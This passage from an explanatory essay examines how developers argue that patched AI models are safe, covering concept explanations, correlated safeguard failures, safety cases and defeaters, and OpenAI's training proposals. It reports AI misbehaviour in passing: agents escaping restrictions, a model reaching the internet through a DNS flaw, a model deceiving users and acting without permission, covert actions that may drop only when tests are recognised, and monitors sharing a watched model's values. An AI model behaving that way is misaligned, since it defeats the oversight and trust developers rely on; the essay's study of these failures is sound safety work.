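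The concept readings were often wrong, however. Average precision was 23% on scenes held out from training, so a reading that a concept applied was usually incorrect. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poor reading can still be informative. For instance, the car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began the tests at lower speeds. The team later discovered that nobody had set up the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit them, and a separate emergency system had been braking each time.

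Tests of the car's behaviour would have shown a perfect record with cyclists, so this is a strong example of what an internal explanation can add. The explanation also points to a repair, which is to give the planner the missing information. But the low reading could equally have come from a bad concept detector, so the team had to examine the planner's inputs to find out.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) ask for stronger evidence that a concept causes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. One of them also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. A concept may become active whenever a car stops, yet play no part in making it stop. Kenny and colleagues call their explanations causally faithful because the final layer receives only the concept readings. This shows that the readings together determine the car's choice, but not that any particular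 one does. In one of their track tests, they also used a simpler design in which the concept readings had no effect on the planner.

Rountree and colleagues train a network to meet three conditions. Changing the representation of a concept that doesn't apply should not change the output. The concepts that do apply should be enough to produce the right output. The separate effects of the concepts should add up to their total effect. A repair team could use measurements of such effects to decide whether a concept is worth investigating. The measurements cover only how concepts affect the output, so the team would still need to find out why the network applied the wrong concept.

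### Origin and mechanism

A developer can know what in training caused a failure, such as the data, rewards or omissions that taught the model to behave that way, or know the mechanism that produces the behaviour now, such as the toxic persona feature. So far, knowing the cause in training has led to more repairs. OpenAI removed the reward that had favoured goblins, and Anthropic's researchers reduced blackmail after concluding that their safety training had left a gap. Inoculation prompting also came from an idea about what models learn when they are rewarded for cheating.

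The likely reason is that developers already control the training, so they can remove a reward or a batch of examples once they find that it caused a failure. If they instead find that an internal feature is involved, they still have to work out how to change it without damaging anything else, and Hase and colleagues' results show that its location may not tell them where to intervene. As the goblin case showed, however, removing bad data helps only later models.

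Knowledge of mechanisms has been more useful for detecting and diagnosing failures than for repairing them. The toxic persona feature revealed a change that the misconduct tests had missed, and the cyclist reading led the team to a fault that the emergency system had hidden. Such findings can also help developers trace a failure to its origin. If a feature suddenly becomes more active during training, they can check the examples that came just before.

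These studies don't fairly compare knowing a failure's origin with knowing its mechanism, because none of them had separate teams use each kind of knowledge to repair the same failure. A fair comparison would also need a third team that knew neither and tried repairs until one worked. That team might do quite well, since thirty-five steps of ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Chen and colleagues' automated agents improved models on tests they had never seen. To find out whether either kind of knowledge helped, researchers would have to test all three repairs under conditions that none of the teams had prepared for.

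## What should a safety argument show when its fixes are not understood?

Developers often have to release a patched model before anyone can explain why the patch works. They usually add more safeguards, such as a filter or a monitor, to catch what the safety training misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it gives less protection when the safeguards fail in the same cases.

### When safeguards fail together

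Suppose a model's safety training misses 1% of dangerous requests, and an outside filter also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, 0.01% of dangerous requests get past both safeguards, or one in 10,000. But if the filter misses half of the requests that the training misses, 0.5% get past both, or one in 200. The filter misses 1% overall in both cases, so a developer who tests each safeguard separately can't tell which case applies.

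A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami disabled nearly all of the emergency diesel generators. Two safeguards on a language model could share a weakness if the developer trained both on the same list of dangerous requests, or if one is a filter built from the model it protects. In Lynch and colleagues' labelling test, Claude models often mislabelled refusals by other Claude models when the stated consequence was training against such refusals. A monitor with the same values as the model it watches may classify that model's misconduct as acceptable.

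Software engineers once hoped that if separate people wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently, and a majority vote could decide each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed an acceptance test, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million simulated inputs.

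Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence. Some of the shared failures came from geometry that is easy to get wrong, such as the angle formed by three points on one line. The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers, so its figures don't carry over to other software, but it showed that keeping programmers apart doesn't guarantee independent failures.

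Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical reason for this in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. It's higher for hard inputs than for easy ones. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

p² + variance of θ

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Suppose two filters always catch the easiest 90% of dangerous requests, but each has a 10% chance of missing any one of the rest, perhaps because those are in an uncommon language. Each filter then misses 1% of dangerous requests overall. Both miss the same request in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases, ten times the rate for independent failures, even if their developers worked separately.

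A developer can measure how often two safeguards miss the same request by testing both on the same requests, without explaining either. But this takes many more tests. By the 3/n rule, testing one safeguard on 300 requests without a miss gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. Showing that the pair misses no more than 0.01% takes 30,000 requests, none of which get past both. Without joint tests or an explanation, the developer can only say that the two safeguards together miss no more than the better one misses alone. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates is claiming that the safeguards fail for different reasons, and needs evidence for that.

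### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine how far this problem affects methods for making AI systems safe. They point out that ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

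Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable model. Dung and Mai also considered debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal values. The remaining two would cost much more. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and trains a stronger AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

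They judged that the three cheap techniques share five weaknesses: each might fail if models become very capable or improve in sudden jumps, if models learn early to feign good behaviour, if narrow bad training data causes emergent misalignment, if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it, or if safety training generalises in dangerous ways. The two techniques that rely on AI supervision could also fail if the AIs collude. So a company that combines all three may have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide.

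Dangerous generalisation threatened every technique except Scientist AI. It is also the weakness most closely connected with missing explanations, because nobody can predict how safety training will affect behaviour outside the training examples. Adding a second training method doesn't help much if both depend on the same unexplained step.

Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reading and reasoning rather than by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness could fail under the same conditions, but the comparison can't be used to calculate how often both would fail. Some entries are also doubtful. In their summary table, iterated amplification has no problems with deception or collusion, but they say in their discussion that it may have both. They recommend combining debate with representation engineering because the two would cover almost all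 of each other's weaknesses, but their table lists both as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques they compared.

### What a safety case contains

A list of safeguards doesn't show whether they are enough. In several industries, the people responsible for a dangerous system must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced the practice in 1965. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for future models. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety is probably infeasible, and asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

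A safety case has a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for customers to use as a writing assistant". The developer breaks this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a developer may claim that a patched model won't help people make weapons, and cite as evidence that it refused 3,000 such requests in a test. The developer then has to show that the test requests resemble real ones and that the model would treat real ones the same way.

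Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The term comes from philosophy, where John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a conversation in which the patched model did help. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the model refused the 3,000 requests because it recognised a test, those refusals are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Safety engineers also look for flaws in the evidence itself, such as a judge model that counted some harmful answers as refusals.

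For each defeater, the developer has to show that it doesn't apply, change the system so that it no longer matters, or record it as a remaining doubt. An unexplained patch leaves more undercutting defeaters unresolved, and running more tests of the same kind does little to resolve them.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think those systems are safe enough. A developer could do this without explaining why a patch works. For example, the developer might have good reason to think a system is safe because the system can't reach anything valuable, and still have no idea why the safety training succeeds.

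A safety case that relies on the training itself has to show more. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company would use debate to train the AI to be honest. The safety argument depends on four claims: the AI has become good at debating, being good at debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. Tests can show how well the AI debates, and engineers can check how much damage an error would do. But inferring honesty from debating skill requires a theory of what debate training rewards, and much of the further research the paper calls for concerns this step.

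### What other industries expect

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this new work with established practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and they revise the case until they retire the system. They list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and remove the ones they can. For the rest, they reduce the risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it was worth. They record each hazard in a log, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

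Safety cases for AI usually concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that many of them treat a system as safe because its developer couldn't find a problem with it. Airlines rely on the decisions engineers made throughout an aircraft's design to prevent a crash, as well as on tests in which it didn't crash. The researchers also criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. None of the AI safety cases they list had gone through formal peer review.

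A long safety case can also be useless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers. Many had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Feakins and colleagues use Haddon-Cave's term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what their writers already believe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly thinks writing in defence of a conclusion distorts people's judgment, and would prefer developers to publish reports on the risks.

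Feakins and colleagues don't directly address a limit of the comparison with aircraft. An aircraft designer's decisions count as evidence because engineers understand how metal, fuel and air behave. A record of an AI developer's choice of training examples shows care, but it doesn't show that the choice had the intended effect.

As an example of an implicit argument about reducing risk, they cite the training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut covert actions in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer may accept what remains as residual risk. But part of that improvement may depend on the models recognising tests, in which case whoever accepts the residual risk could be underestimating it by a large factor. A safety case should therefore give both the measured rate and, where possible, a more pessimistic rate that would apply if the main open defeater were true.

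### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

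Much of the evidence OpenAI asks for concerns training. It asks developers to review the training data, automatically and by hand, and to adjust the graders that score a model's answers so that they penalise cheating. It also asks them to keep graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, because a model that learns to please a grader there may learn to hide its reasoning. Developers are also expected to run alignment tests, including worst-case ones, and track whether the model recognises them, with thresholds that block further progress. Other guidelines concern containment, live monitoring and records that nobody can alter.

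thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the organisational requirements too. Staff should argue in advance for how a run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve it, and the company should be able to pause it and return to an earlier version. After an incident, investigators should look for the root cause.

Neither summary requires a developer to explain why alignment training works. The search for root causes comes closest, but it begins only after a failure. A developer could trace one incident to a badly designed reward, fix the reward, and still not know why the rest of the training made the model behave well. Reviewing the data and graders gives some evidence about causes, since it can show that training didn't obviously reward misconduct. thezvi doubts that following every guideline would amount to a safety case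 for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries about relying on a list of risks, because the list will omit whatever nobody has thought of.

Tests alone can justify not releasing a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users about its actions and went ahead without permission more often than its predecessor did. The company could act on these results without explaining them. If the tests had been misleading, it would have lost a product it could have sold, whereas misleading tests that favour a release can harm other people.

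By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases itself. The company admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends more on isolating and monitoring its models. It also expects alignment to matter more as a model gets wider access. The company will therefore rely most on alignment, its least understood safeguard, when a model can do the most damage, so a safety case for release needs a stronger argument for the safety training than one for research does.

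Outside assessors may supply part of a safety argument. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims. One is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. This is a claim about cause, and Apollo will have access to training data and intermediate versions of the models. Goodfire will study the models' internals. If Apollo confirms the claim, it will have ruled out one cause of misconduct but will not have explained why the models behave well.

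### A draft for one patch

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that took unwanted actions during internal use, which tests before release had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is encouraging evidence for the tests, although the company had added several safeguards at once.

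Suppose a company has a coding agent that sometimes deletes files without asking, and fine-tunes it to ask first. The main claim in the safety case for this patch might be that the patched agent is safe enough for the company's own programmers to use for 12 weeks, on the kinds of tasks it was tested on, with every file backed up.

| Claim | Evidence | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch reduces unwanted deletions. | The unpatched agent failed in 5% of tasks. The patched agent completed 3,000 new tasks without a failure. | Tests alone |
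| The patch has not damaged other safety behaviour. | The company reran all its earlier safety tests on the patched agent. | Tests alone, for the failures they cover |
| The agent behaves in real use as it does in tests. | The test tasks came from real projects. | Needs an explanation, or evidence from monitored use |
| The patch works on unfamiliar kinds of task. | None | Needs an explanation |
| A monitor catches most of the deletions that the patch fails to prevent. | The monitor caught 90% of the deletions that engineers staged. | Needs joint tests, or an explanation of why the two fail differently |
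| The company can stop the agent and restore lost files. | Engineers did both in practice drills. | Tests alone |
| The patch will survive the next update of the model. | None | Needs an explanation, or new tests after the update |

The clean run of 3,000 tasks gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the programmers run 2,000 tasks a week, the agent might delete files without permission twice a week, or 24 times in 12 weeks. If the monitor misses 10% of these deletions, as it did with the staged ones, two or three will go unnoticed. If it misses half, because the patch and the monitor fail on the same confusing tasks, 12 will. Even if it misses all 24, the programmers can restore the files from backups when they find them missing. The company can therefore accept the worst case without explaining how the patch and the monitor fail.

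The claim about real use is harder, because the 0.1% figure depends on it. If the patch works only when the agent recognises a test, the agent would still delete files in 5% of real tasks, or 100 times a week. A monitor that caught only half of these deletions would report about 50 in the first week, and the company would know that its argument had failed. The monitor exposes a large error quickly, while the damage is small, but it doesn't prove the claim in advance.

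### Reducing what needs an explanation

The company has no evidence for the table's claims about unfamiliar tasks and future versions. The main claim doesn't depend on them, because the company has restricted the agent to tested tasks and will retest it after every update. Limits on use can make a claim unnecessary, but only if something other than the model's good behaviour enforces them. If the only barrier is an instruction telling the model to decline unfamiliar tasks, the developer has added a second unexplained patch.

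Ordinary engineering can fail too. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in September a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of OpenAI's domain name system, which translates web addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. But engineers understand how such a network should work, so they can identify the flaw, explain why it let the model through and check that the repair closes it. A safety argument that relies partly on the model's surroundings still needs explanations, but that part concerns systems people know how to explain.

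Monitoring can substitute for an explanation only if someone will notice the failures. A programmer will eventually discover that a file is missing, but an AI research assistant might slightly alter a result without anyone noticing, and a monitor won't flag the change if it doesn't classify it as misconduct. For failures of this kind, the developer can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that the patch works.

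The ability to withdraw a model limits how long a failure can continue. IT之家 also describes an OpenAI system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. A chatbot with 10 million uses a day would give about 4,000 more answers in that time, but it would give 140 million if nobody noticed the failure for two weeks. A safety case should therefore estimate how long people will take to notice a failure and decide to act, as well as how quickly the system can stop the model's output.

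Withdrawal also has to be possible. A company can switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Some harm can't be undone either, such as when someone has read instructions for a weapon. If a single failure could do irreversible harm, the company can't rely on finding errors in its argument during use. It has to answer the defeaters before release, or keep the model away from people and tools that could turn the failure into harm.
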